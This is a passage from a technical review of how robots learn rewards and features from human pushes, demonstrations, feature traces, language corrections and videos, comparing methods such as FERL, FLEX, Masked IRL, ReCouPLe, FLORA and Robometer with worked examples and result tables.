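Here k is the number of torques in a push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. In an invented example with two directions and λ = 1, the robot's model includes only height. Someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 1 sideways. The squared effort is 10, but 9 would have been enough for the same change in height, so β is 1. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the squared effort is 25 and β falls to about 0.06. Most of that effort did not change the height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

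The robot then scales the usual update by p, the probability that a known feature explains the push:

w ← w + αp(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

To relate β to p, the researchers used recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. In a user study with 12 participants, when the pushes concerned a missing feature, this robot had lower regret than one that trusted every push (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was known. Participants noticed less unintended learning but did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't do what the person wants.

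### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

When β is low, a robot using Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) asks the person to teach it with feature traces, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* explains. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that the feature decreases throughout. To teach closeness to the laptop, they start at several heights above the keyboard and move outwards in several directions. They don't have to assign numbers to states, which people do unreliably.

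A small neural network φ learns to compute the feature from the state. The method treats the order of two states in a trace like an answer to a comparison. It models P(s above s′), the probability that the feature is stronger in s than in s′, as the logistic function of φ(s) − φ(s′). For every pair in which s comes before s′ in a trace, the training loss is −log P(s above s′). If the network gives the earlier state a value of 2 and the later one 0, the loss is 0.13. If the values are reversed, the loss is 2.13, so the network learns to give earlier states higher values. The traces in the experiments had 31 states on average, which makes 465 pairs per trace and 4,650 for ten traces.

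If the network were trained only on the order of states within each trace, it could assign one trace values from 10 down to 8 and another values from 3 down to 1. A further loss term therefore encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low value. It penalises any difference between the values the network assigns to two starting states or to two end states. If a trace has to start or end between the high and low values, the person can specify the level as a percentage.

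The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it could not explain and applies the correction update to the new feature. In the laptop example, the push reduced closeness to the laptop, so the new weight becomes negative and the robot plans a path around the keyboard.

People who knew the method first taught six features on a real seven-joint arm. Four traces each were enough for height above the table and closeness to the laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more, and the network learned only its general shape. The researchers then compared FERL with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations, on three tasks where one feature was missing and both methods had the rest. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though a demonstration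 contained about twice as many states as a trace. When the expert taught every feature from scratch, deep IRL eventually did well on a reward that depended only on height, but it did worse than FERL when two or three features mattered.

Because of the pandemic, twelve novices with technical backgrounds taught the robot in a simulator, dragging the arm with a mouse to give ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much better than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though 12 people are too few to show that they were equally good. When only one feature was missing, the novices' features led to a better reward than deep IRL with an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When all the features came from novices, this advantage disappeared because the errors in several features combined.

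The researchers told the novices which features to teach, and experts supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights. The experiments therefore don't show whether an owner who has just pushed the arm can identify the missing feature and teach it. Some wishes would also be hard to turn into traces. For example, someone who wants the robot's movement to feel comfortable may not know where a trace should start.

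*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) presents a way to learn features without requiring the person to identify them. People who are customising a robot try out the behaviours that interest them and skip the rest. The method trains a network to represent behaviours so that those a person explored lie apart from those they ignored, and uses this representation as features for learning preferences. However, browsing only shows which differences between behaviours people notice. If an owner has never seen the arm near a laptop, their browsing won't show whether they care about laptops.

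### When the laptop moves

A feature that worked during the lesson can fail after somebody rearranges the table. FERL's network receives the positions of all the objects. If the laptop never moved during the lesson, the traces do not show whether the feature belongs to the laptop, to a vase that stood on it or to that part of the table. When the laptop moves, the robot's existing features do not seem to explain the owner's next push, so it asks to be taught a feature it has already learned. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the list of features could grow without limit in this way and lead to false associations.

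Their method checks whether an old feature would explain the push if it had moved with the object. It shifts the planned and corrected trajectories back by the distance the laptop has moved, then recalculates the confidence. In their simulation, the laptop feature was zero along both trajectories near the laptop's new position. After the shift, it was 20.13 for the planned trajectory and 18.6 for the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The push could therefore be explained as an attempt to avoid the laptop, so the robot moved the laptop feature to the new position. If no shifted feature explains the push, the robot asks for traces.

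The evidence is a few illustrative cases with a simulated arm and two objects. The method also can't correct a feature that poor traces made wrong from the start.

*Learning from Physical Human Feedback* (Shek, Su and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by tying every preference to an object. The method trains a policy in advance on computer-generated motions in which objects attract or repel the robot's hand and may also make it turn a certain way. One part of the policy, shared by all objects, determines how these influences combine. A few numbers for each object determine whether it attracts or repels the hand and at what angle the hand should face it. After a correction, the method changes only those numbers, so it can adapt within about a second.

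They tested it on a real arm that carried cans past a human inspector and had to learn to hold them close to the inspector at a particular angle. One correction was enough, and the behaviour carried over to five new scenes. They compared it with three other ways of learning from physical feedback:

- A robot that learned linear weights from one push did best of all when the researchers gave it exactly the two features that mattered. When it had to choose among distances to six things and 180 possible angles, it learned the distance fairly well but the angle badly.

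- Mehta and Losey's unified method, which trains a neural reward, did well in the original scene after ten corrections but not in the new ones.

- FERL did badly in both, also with ten corrections. The researchers limited its training to two minutes, and its results improved with more time.

The linear method worked when it had the right features, which suggests that finding the features was harder than updating the weights. Shek and colleagues solve this problem for a narrow class of preferences, in which an object attracts the hand, repels it or determines its angle. Their robot learns a policy rather than a reward, so it has no weights for calculating how long a detour is worth making. Attraction to the inspector sometimes kept the arm from reaching its goal, and the researchers had to add a planner that forced it to get there.

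### Features whose importance depends on context

An owner may not mind the robot's arm passing close to a cold stove but want it well away from a hot one. Adding the stove's heat as another feature of a linear reward does not capture this. The arm can't change the heat, so the heat term is the same for all paths of equal duration and does not affect the choice between them.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the owner's underlying preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, and that only the importance of the distance changes. They pass each feature through a learned function f that also receives the whole state:

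φ′(s) = f(φ(s), s)

The robot then learns its weights for these "calibrated" features. Suppose the arm's closeness to the stove is 0.8 and the weight is −5. The function might change 0.8 to 0 when the stove is cold, giving no penalty, and leave it at 0.8 when the stove is hot, giving a penalty of 4. For an owner who cares more about speed, the robot can use a weight closer to zero on the same calibrated feature without relearning how heat affects it.

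To train f, the robot shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that the states are equal, even if the arm is closer to the stove in one. These answers teach the robot which differences to ignore. The training again uses the logistic likelihood.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. With simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learn the effects of context implicitly, and its reward was up to 15% more accurate after five to ten questions. This reduction applies only to the questions used to learn the reward's weights. In the experiment where context affected only one feature, each method had already used 100 questions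 to train its representation. The simulated user also told the robot which feature context affected, which helped their method. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own preferences. These differed from person to person, so a manufacturer could not simply train the representation once for everybody.

### Describing features in words

Someone who says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" names the missing feature and gives the reason for it, which a push can't do. ALGAE (Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations), published by Peng and colleagues in 2024, uses a language model to propose new features in response to such corrections and to demonstrations. It only ever adds features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX that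 can also broaden and remove them. After each correction, a language model applies up to three operations in a fixed order:

1. **Add.** The model judges whether the existing features cover what the person said. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes the code that computes it, for example the distance between the hand and the laptop.

2. **Generalise.** The model infers the purpose of the correction and checks whether a feature should apply more widely. If the person wants to protect electronics, distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices, and the model rewrites the code accordingly.

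3. **Mask.** The model decides for each feature whether it is still relevant and removes it if not. (Related methods mask the inputs of a neural reward in a similar way.)

The words determine only which features exist. FLEX then estimates the weights from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. This division makes sense because a demonstration shows how someone trades clearance against distance, but not what they were keeping clear of. However, the division also discards part of what people say. If an owner asks the robot to stay "even further" from the laptop, FLEX determines that it already has the right feature and does not use "further" to change that feature's weight.

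The researchers first tested FLEX in a simulated grid world, where a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous terrain. They compared it with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list of features and only masks them, and with a method that asks the language model once for a complete new list. The table gives the normalised reward, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

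| Edits needed | ALGAE | Masking only | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed each scenario to need particular edits, so ALGAE was bound to do poorly in those that required removing or broadening a feature. The comparison with the single request is more informative, because that method could make any edit and still did worse in every row. Splitting the task into separate decisions evidently helped the language model.

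When each operation was tested separately in 105 trials, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one error. FLEX used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so a current model might make fewer errors.

A longer test with a simulated Franka arm shows why a robot needs to revise its features as well as add to them. In one sequence, the arm carries coffee across a table whose contents change after each correction. The user first asks it to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking the bowl matters, and then tells it to protect a laptop. When the bowl and laptop end up in the same place, the two features pull the arm in opposite directions, and the user tells the robot to forget the bowl. Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The arm avoids both, so the user is satisfied, but the robot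 has no feature for phones. This becomes apparent only when somebody removes the laptop and the arm passes over the phone.

FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well at every stage, including earlier ones. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they picked up irrelevant features or did not generalize from the laptop to other electronics. The phone example also shows a limit of any method that relies on corrections, since an owner has no reason to correct a robot that behaves well for the wrong reason.

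In the user study, 12 participants, five of them new to robots, saw the robot's current motion and the desired one, and typed corrections in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding their intent, and did not rate it significantly easier to use than either method.

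This part of the study took place in simulation because some of the other methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers then combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. The study therefore shows that FLEX can handle the way people actually phrase corrections, but nobody has yet used it to correct a physical robot during a task.

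These tests also used preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and candles away from paper. The researchers say that the language model's common sense handles these easily but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Suppose an owner wants the mug kept away from one wooden bowl because it was a present. The language model might extend this to all wooden objects or all bowls, and later remove the feature because bowls don't normally matter when carrying coffee. Owners mainly need to teach a robot the preferences that other people don't share, and FLEX has the least information about those.

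### Known positions or camera images

A robot in a kitchen starts with camera images, but the robots in the experiments above received a scene description prepared in advance.

| Method | What the robot received about the scene |
|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | Positions of the objects and the person |
| FERL | Positions of the robot's joints and the objects, or the orientation of its hand |
| Lourenço and colleagues | Positions of the objects, and which of them had moved |
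| Shek and colleagues | Identity, position and orientation of every object |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 23 numbers, including positions and, for example, the stove's heat and the cup's fullness |
| FLEX | A list of named objects with their positions and properties, such as "electronic" |

A vision system could supply the positions, as FERL suggests, but its errors would then enter every feature. Training a feature directly on images is much harder, because even a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than 900,000 numbers. FERL reports that a full description of the arm and objects in 97 numbers was already too much for a handful of traces, because the network picked up accidental patterns. The network learned good features only when it was trained on either 27 position coordinates or the orientation of the hand, not both together.

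*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, published by Bobu, Paxton and colleagues in 2022, describes a way to teach a robot spatial concepts such as "near" or "upright". In a simulator, where the exact position of every object is available, a network can learn the concept from a small number of human answers. That network then labels a large set of simulated sensor readings, and a second network learns to recognise the concept from those readings without further human answers. The real robot uses the second network, which works from point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that a depth camera produces.

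This works for concepts that depend on geometry and for objects the simulator can represent. A depth camera does not show whether a stove is hot, and a point cloud of a closed cup is the same whether the cup is full or empty. To find out, a robot would need other sensors or have to ask a person.

Generating features from language still requires perception. The code that FLEX writes for a laptop feature searches the list of objects for anything with the property "laptop". If the vision system has missed the laptop or classified it as a book, the search finds nothing and the feature is zero along every path, so no weight on it can make the arm go around the laptop.

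## Learning rewards with deep neural networks

Every method in the previous section needs somebody, or a language model, to identify each feature before the robot can put a weight on it. Deep IRL does without the list, because a neural network computes the reward directly from the raw state or even a camera image:

R(s) = r_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters. The network can represent rewards that no weighted sum of its inputs could, such as the previous section's penalty for being close to a hot stove. But it has thousands of parameters instead of four weights, and none of them means anything by itself.

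### Training a reward network

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) trained a reward network with the same maximum entropy likelihood that Ziebart and colleagues used for linear rewards. The gradient becomes a sum over states:

gradient = Σ (visits in the demonstrations − visits the model expects) × ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ

The last factor says how much the reward of state s changes when a parameter changes. For a linear reward it is simply φ(s), so the formula turns back into the difference between the average features. One round of training has four steps:

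1. The network computes a reward for every state.

2. A planner works out how a noisily rational person would behave under those rewards, and how often they would visit each state.

3. The algorithm subtracts these expected visits from the visits in the demonstrations.

4. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network, converts the differences into changes to the parameters.

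Suppose the person never carries the mug through the spot beside the laptop, but the model predicts an average of 0.4 visits there. The difference of −0.4 lowers the reward of that spot and of every other spot the network represents similarly. This lets the network generalise, but it can also cause errors.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested learning rewards with deep neural networks on small artificial problems, using simulated demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. Their algorithm solves the whole planning problem again in every round and requires a model of what each action does, and neither is practical for a robot arm.

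### Estimating the normalising sum from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, made the method work on a real arm by estimating the normalising sum from the robot's own attempts. If the robot draws M trajectories, and q(τ) is the probability with which it draws trajectory τ, the estimate is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for how often the robot tries each path. Suppose that, with the relaxed owner's rewards for the three mug paths, the robot makes ten attempts and tries A six times, B three times and C once. Without the division, the algorithm would estimate that this owner takes A with probability 0.53, only because the robot tried it so often. With the division, it gets the correct value of 0.28. However, no correction helps with a path that the robot never tries.

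The estimate is therefore best when the robot mostly tries trajectories that score well under the current reward. In each round of guided cost learning, the robot makes a few attempts, the algorithm updates the reward using all the attempts so far, and the robot then improves its behaviour a little under the new reward.

The researchers guided a PR2 robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, placing a plate in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. With guided cost learning, the robot then succeeded in 100% of attempts with the plate and 84.7% with the almonds. With an earlier method, whose samples did not adapt to the reward, it succeeded in 0% and 10%. When guided cost learning used a linear reward on the same raw inputs, the robot never poured successfully. With a reward that the researchers wrote by hand for the plate task, the robot used so much force that it cracked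 a plate.

### Training against a discriminator

An adversarial version casts the same problem as a contest between two learners. A discriminator tries to tell the person's actions from the robot's, and the robot tries to act so that it can't. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the discriminator the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

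where D is the estimated probability that the person produced the action, π(a|s) is how often the robot takes it, and f is a learned function. The robot's reward for the action is log D − log(1 − D). If exp(f) is 0.6 and the robot takes the action only 20% of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.1. Once the robot takes it 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero, so the robot has no reason to take it more often.

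At that point, though, exp(f) just equals the person's own probability of taking the action. The learned function tells the robot which actions to copy in the setting where it learned them, and it goes on recommending the same actions after the setting has changed. To get a reward that carries over, Fu and colleagues split the function into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h are the shaping terms discussed earlier. They absorb the part of f that depends on where an action leads, leaving g as the reward of the state itself. If actions have predictable results, the person's reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a further technical condition, then g equals the true reward up to a constant. In simulated tests, the method did about as well as direct imitation when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed.

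### How a network fits an accident

Hand-written features restrict what a reward can depend on. A neural network has no such restriction, so it may use anything in its input that correlates with what the person did. For example, a person might demonstrate moving a mug in a curve around a laptop, which also brings the mug closer to them. That demonstration alone doesn't show whether they want the mug away from the laptop, close to themselves, or on a curved path.

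Finn and colleagues found that a learned reward did not transfer well to a new cup position. Their robot poured successfully 84.7% of the time when it continued to learn the reward while practising with the cup in the new position. When it reused the finished reward and only practised, it succeeded 34% of the time, because the reward explained the demonstrations only locally. They also tried to learn a reward from raw camera pixels but gave up because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

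In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In every training comparison, the larger cube was red. A reward network that took images as input predicted 83% of new comparisons correctly when the colours stayed the same. When the researchers swapped the colours, it got 17% right, far worse than guessing, because it had mostly learned to prefer red. A network trained on pulling the larger cube had mostly learned the same preference, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%.

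Testing the reward on more scenes of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Collecting more such comparisons doesn't solve it, because each one supports "large" and "red" equally. In a related test, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task hardly helped the standard methods. An owner's demonstrations have the same weakness if the laptop never moves.

### Masks from a language model

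An owner could prevent much of this confusion by telling the robot what matters. *Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Its reward network takes the state and the instruction as input, so one network can represent the rewards for many preferences. In the paper's task, the robot carries a mug to a person at a table with a laptop. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table.

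For each demonstration, the language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, the correct mask keeps the six numbers that give the positions of the hand and the laptop.

The obvious way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model makes a mistake, the network then loses information that it needs. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty during training. It changes one irrelevant number at a time by a random amount between 0 and 1, and measures how much the reward moves:

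masking loss = Σ |r(state with number j changed) − r(state)|

The sum runs over the states in the demonstrations and the numbers marked irrelevant. If moving the person's chair changed the reward from 2.0 to 1.4 under the laptop instruction, that would add 0.6 to this loss. The network is trained to minimise the usual IRL loss plus λ times this loss. The reward can still depend on a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant, if the demonstrations support this strongly enough.

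People also give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away". A second language model (GPT-5) then compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for an instruction that would explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model writes "Stay away from the table". If several instructions fit, it returns them all.

The simulated test used five features: the mug's orientation and the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each feature, a simulated owner could prefer a high value, prefer a low value, or be indifferent. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 excluding indifference to all five. The researchers trained the networks on 40 of these preferences and fine-tuned them on 30 others, with up to ten demonstrations each. They then measured how often each learned reward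 ranked the better of two new trajectories higher.

Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an existing method that gives the network the instruction but uses no masks. That method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, particularly with many demonstrations.

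The clarification step found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how good the masks were with and without it.

| Instruction given to the language model | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction mostly removes false alarms, although even with a clear instruction, about a fifth of the numbers the model marked as relevant did not matter. These tests covered only vague instructions about a single feature. An instruction such as "careful" is much harder to interpret when the person cares about three things.

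In the test on a real robot, two experts guided a Franka arm through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. On preferences not in the training data, trajectories chosen with Masked IRL's reward had 44.8% less regret than those chosen with the method without masks. With perfect masks the reduction was 59.4%, so better language models could still improve the result considerably. The robot chose among recorded trajectories in this evaluation and did not plan new ones.

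The 1,200 demonstrations are far more than any owner would give. A manufacturer could collect them once, and an owner would then only have to state a preference or add a few demonstrations. This works if owners' preferences resemble those in the training data, but 50 combinations of five known features are a narrow sample of what people might want. Masked IRL also reads the positions of all the objects from a prepared list, as most of the methods in the previous section do.

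### Comparisons with reasons

A person who compares two trajectories can also give a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues built ReCouPLe to learn from such reasons. An encoder network turns each trajectory τ into a list of numbers φ(τ). A language network with fixed parameters turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, both the same length as φ(τ). The reward for a trajectory is the dot product φ(τ) · θ.

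ReCouPLe then splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This also splits the reward into two parts. In an invented two-dimensional example, ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (0.8, 0.6). The person prefers trajectory A, with φ = (3, 1), to trajectory B, with φ = (1, 4).

| | Reward explained by the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
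|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Two losses adjust the encoder. One applies the logistic likelihood to the explained part alone, which in this example favours A with probability 0.83. The other penalises the squared difference between the remainders, (0.6 − 2.4)² = 3.24, so that only the stated reason accounts for the choice. A looser variant only requires the explained difference to be larger than the unexplained one, which suits trajectories that differ in several ways. A third term stops the encoder from moving the whole reward into the explained part.

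A sentence that gives size as the reason does not by itself show the network what size looks like. If the larger cube were always red, the network could link the reason to colour instead. The researchers therefore trained one encoder on four tasks with the same reason, making the larger cube red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing, so that only size fit the reason in all four. The table gives the share of comparisons that image-based networks predicted correctly.

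| Task | Original colours, one task, no reasons | Swapped colours, one task, no reasons | Swapped colours, four tasks, no reasons | Swapped colours, four tasks, ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Varying the tasks helped a good deal even without reasons, and adding reasons closed most of the remaining gap. A simpler method, which used the reasons as an extra training signal without splitting the reward, scored between 81% and 97%. When the networks received exact positions instead of images, ReCouPLe's advantage was much smaller, and on pulling it did slightly worse than the network without reasons.

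People would not have to explain every answer. In a test with two tasks and exact positions, ReCouPLe got 82% of the picking comparisons right after the colour swap when all the comparisons came with reasons, and 78% when only a quarter did. Varying the wording of the reasons did no harm. On a task absent from training, its reward was better than that of a network without reasons (66% right against 55%) but still weak.

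These experiments all took place in simulation, where a program generated the preferences and the reasons. Real people sometimes give a reason that isn't why they chose, or mention only one of several. ReCouPLe would then put the unstated reasons into the part of the reward that it tries to make equal.

### Rewards that ignore how the scene looks

Another remedy is to remove irrelevant detail from the reward function's input. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present FLORA, which learns a reward from five demonstrations of a task, such as opening a box, and then applies it to other boxes, positions and camera angles.

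In FLORA, a person first marks the objects that matter in one picture, such as the gripper and the lid, which takes about a minute. In each new scene, an image-matching network finds the same objects, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses these points relative to the object, so the reward's inputs do not include the colour of the box or its place on the table.

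FLORA represents the reward as a short program instead of a neural network. A language model writes several candidate programs that compute how far the task has progressed, and a numerical search tunes their constants on three of the five demonstrations. FLORA scores each program on whether its computed progress rises over time and whether it identifies the stages of the task correctly, using the other two demonstrations as a check. The language model then receives the best candidates with their scores and writes improved versions.

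The robot is rewarded at each step for the change in progress, plus a bonus when it reaches a new milestone. It then learns the movement by practising. The table compares FLORA with ReWiND, a neural reward model trained on the same demonstrations and a large robot dataset. In the last three rows, both methods built their rewards using the original box, and the robot practised in the changed scene.

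| Task on a Franka arm | Practice | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 min | 8/20 | 20/20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 min | 5/20 | 20/20 |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 60 min | 0/20 | 9/20 |
| Open the box after a shift of 10 cm each way | 30 min | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Open the box seen from a camera turned by almost 45° | 30 min | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| Open two different boxes | 30 min each | 0/40 | 35/40 |

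On the first two tasks, ReWiND also reached 20 out of 20 after 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage there was speed. In the changed scenes, FLORA often succeeded where ReWiND failed.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points. In simulation, the network followed the progress of successful attempts almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), but it was worse than the program at ranking successes above partial successes and random movements. Its correlation with the true order was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. The network was trained only on successes, in which progress is the same as elapsed time. Removing the colours and textures was therefore not enough to keep it from learning an accidental pattern.

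The five demonstrations also have to differ from one another. On a lever-pulling task, demonstrations that covered only an eighth of the possible positions produced a reward that worked within that range, but its score for ranking attempts in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17.

### Rewards from first-person video of people

People have recorded thousands of hours of themselves doing chores with a camera on their head, far more than any robot owner will demonstrate. Most methods that learn rewards from such video score an image by how soon the person will finish the task. If the person stops to answer the phone, the delay makes these methods score every earlier image as further from the goal than it was.

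In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) learn from single steps instead. For a task such as opening a microwave, they collect clips labeled with that task from two public datasets, Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, and track points on the objects involved. A network learns to predict from one image where those points will move next. When the robot tries the task, the reward for each step is the sum, over all the points, of the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movement, with negative values counted as zero. A point that moves in the predicted direction adds 1, one that moves 60 degrees off adds 0.5, and one that stays still adds nothing.

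The experiment used a Franka arm that had learned each task from ten demonstrations. The arm then practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. For comparison, it repeated the practice with VIP, an earlier reward based on time to completion.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
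| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Practising with VIP as the reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run, the robot learned to move its hand straight to where a fold would end, without folding the cloth. VIP had learned to reward the hand's position, which in successful videos always goes together with a folded cloth. The motion reward avoids this error because it gives nothing unless the cloth moves. It also gave nothing when the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled back as if holding it.

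Each result is an average of only three runs, and the runs varied a lot. VIP is also a single model for many tasks, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task. This gives their models some advantage in the comparison, but hardly enough to explain why VIP undid what the robot had already learned.

### One reward model for many robots

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a single reward model for many tasks and robots. The model starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters, takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates how far the task has progressed in each frame and whether it has succeeded. The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and include many failed attempts.

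For a successful attempt, the training target rises evenly from 0 to 1. A failed attempt has no such target, because nobody has recorded how far the robot got before it dropped the cup. The researchers therefore add comparisons, which the model learns with the usual logistic loss. They produce these without asking anyone, in three ways:

- They pair an attempt with a less successful one at the same task.

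- They pair a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task.

- They play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and rank it below the original.

They tested the model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions to see whether it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation, training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54 and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the best earlier model reached 0.50. This agrees with the network's result in the FLORA experiment, that a model trained only on successes is poor at recognizing failure.

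With Robometer's reward, a Franka arm improved its success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice. With the earlier model's reward, it reached 55%. The earlier model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while practice with the earlier model brought no improvement.

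Robometer processes only a few frames from each video and receives no touch data, so it can miss a brief event or a slipping grip until the result becomes visible. The researchers also warn that it may misjudge rare kinds of failure, and that it cannot recognise dangerous states because they did not train it to do so.

### Task progress or one person's manner

Nearly everyone who asks a robot to open a microwave wants the same result, but owners disagree about how the robot should do it, such as how close its arm may come to them. Most of the rewards in this section measure only whether the robot achieves the result.

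Xu and colleagues prove that FLORA's reward never changes which policy is best for completing the task, which keeps the robot from collecting reward in some way the designer didn't intend. But this guarantee also means that the reward cannot represent an owner's preference for a detour around a laptop, however many times the owner demonstrates it, because the detour requires a different best policy. FLORA's measure of progress can also interfere with task-level preferences. If all the demonstrations attach the legs of a table in the same order, the reward discourages every other order.

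Robometer's training data have a similar gap. Suppose one robot carries a mug over the laptop, another carries it around the laptop, and both deliver it. The training target rises from 0 to 1 in both videos, and training never compares the two because neither was more successful. The comparison loss could also use an owner's judgement that the second is better, but the paper does not report training on such judgements.

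Verghese and Atkeson call their reward a model of human preferences, but because it combines many people's videos, it captures how people usually move a microwave door rather than how one owner likes it moved. The cosine also discards the length of each movement, so a door that swings open gently and one that flies open can earn the same reward per step. In ReCouPLe's tests, the preferred trajectory was either the one that handled the larger cube, as instructed, or the one that scored higher in a simulated benchmark. A personal reason such as "because it stayed away from my laptop" would fit the same formulas, but the researchers have not tried one.

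Of the five, only Masked IRL was tested on preferences about how a task is done. Each simulated owner gave every feature that mattered a weight of the same size, either positive or negative. The test therefore shows that the network can learn which features an owner cares about and whether they want more or less of each, but not that it can learn how much clearance they would give up for a shorter path.

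| Method | Input | What its reward measured in the tests | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | 19 numbers | Preferred distances and mug orientation | New instruction, or fine-tuning on new demonstrations |
| ReCouPLe | Exact state or images | Right object, skilful handling | Train again with new comparisons |
| FLORA | Points tracked in images | Progress | 1 to 8 hours of computation per task |
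| Motion prediction | Points tracked in images | Objects moving as they do in people's videos | Train a new model on other videos |
| Robometer | Video and an instruction | Progress and success | Fine-tuning |

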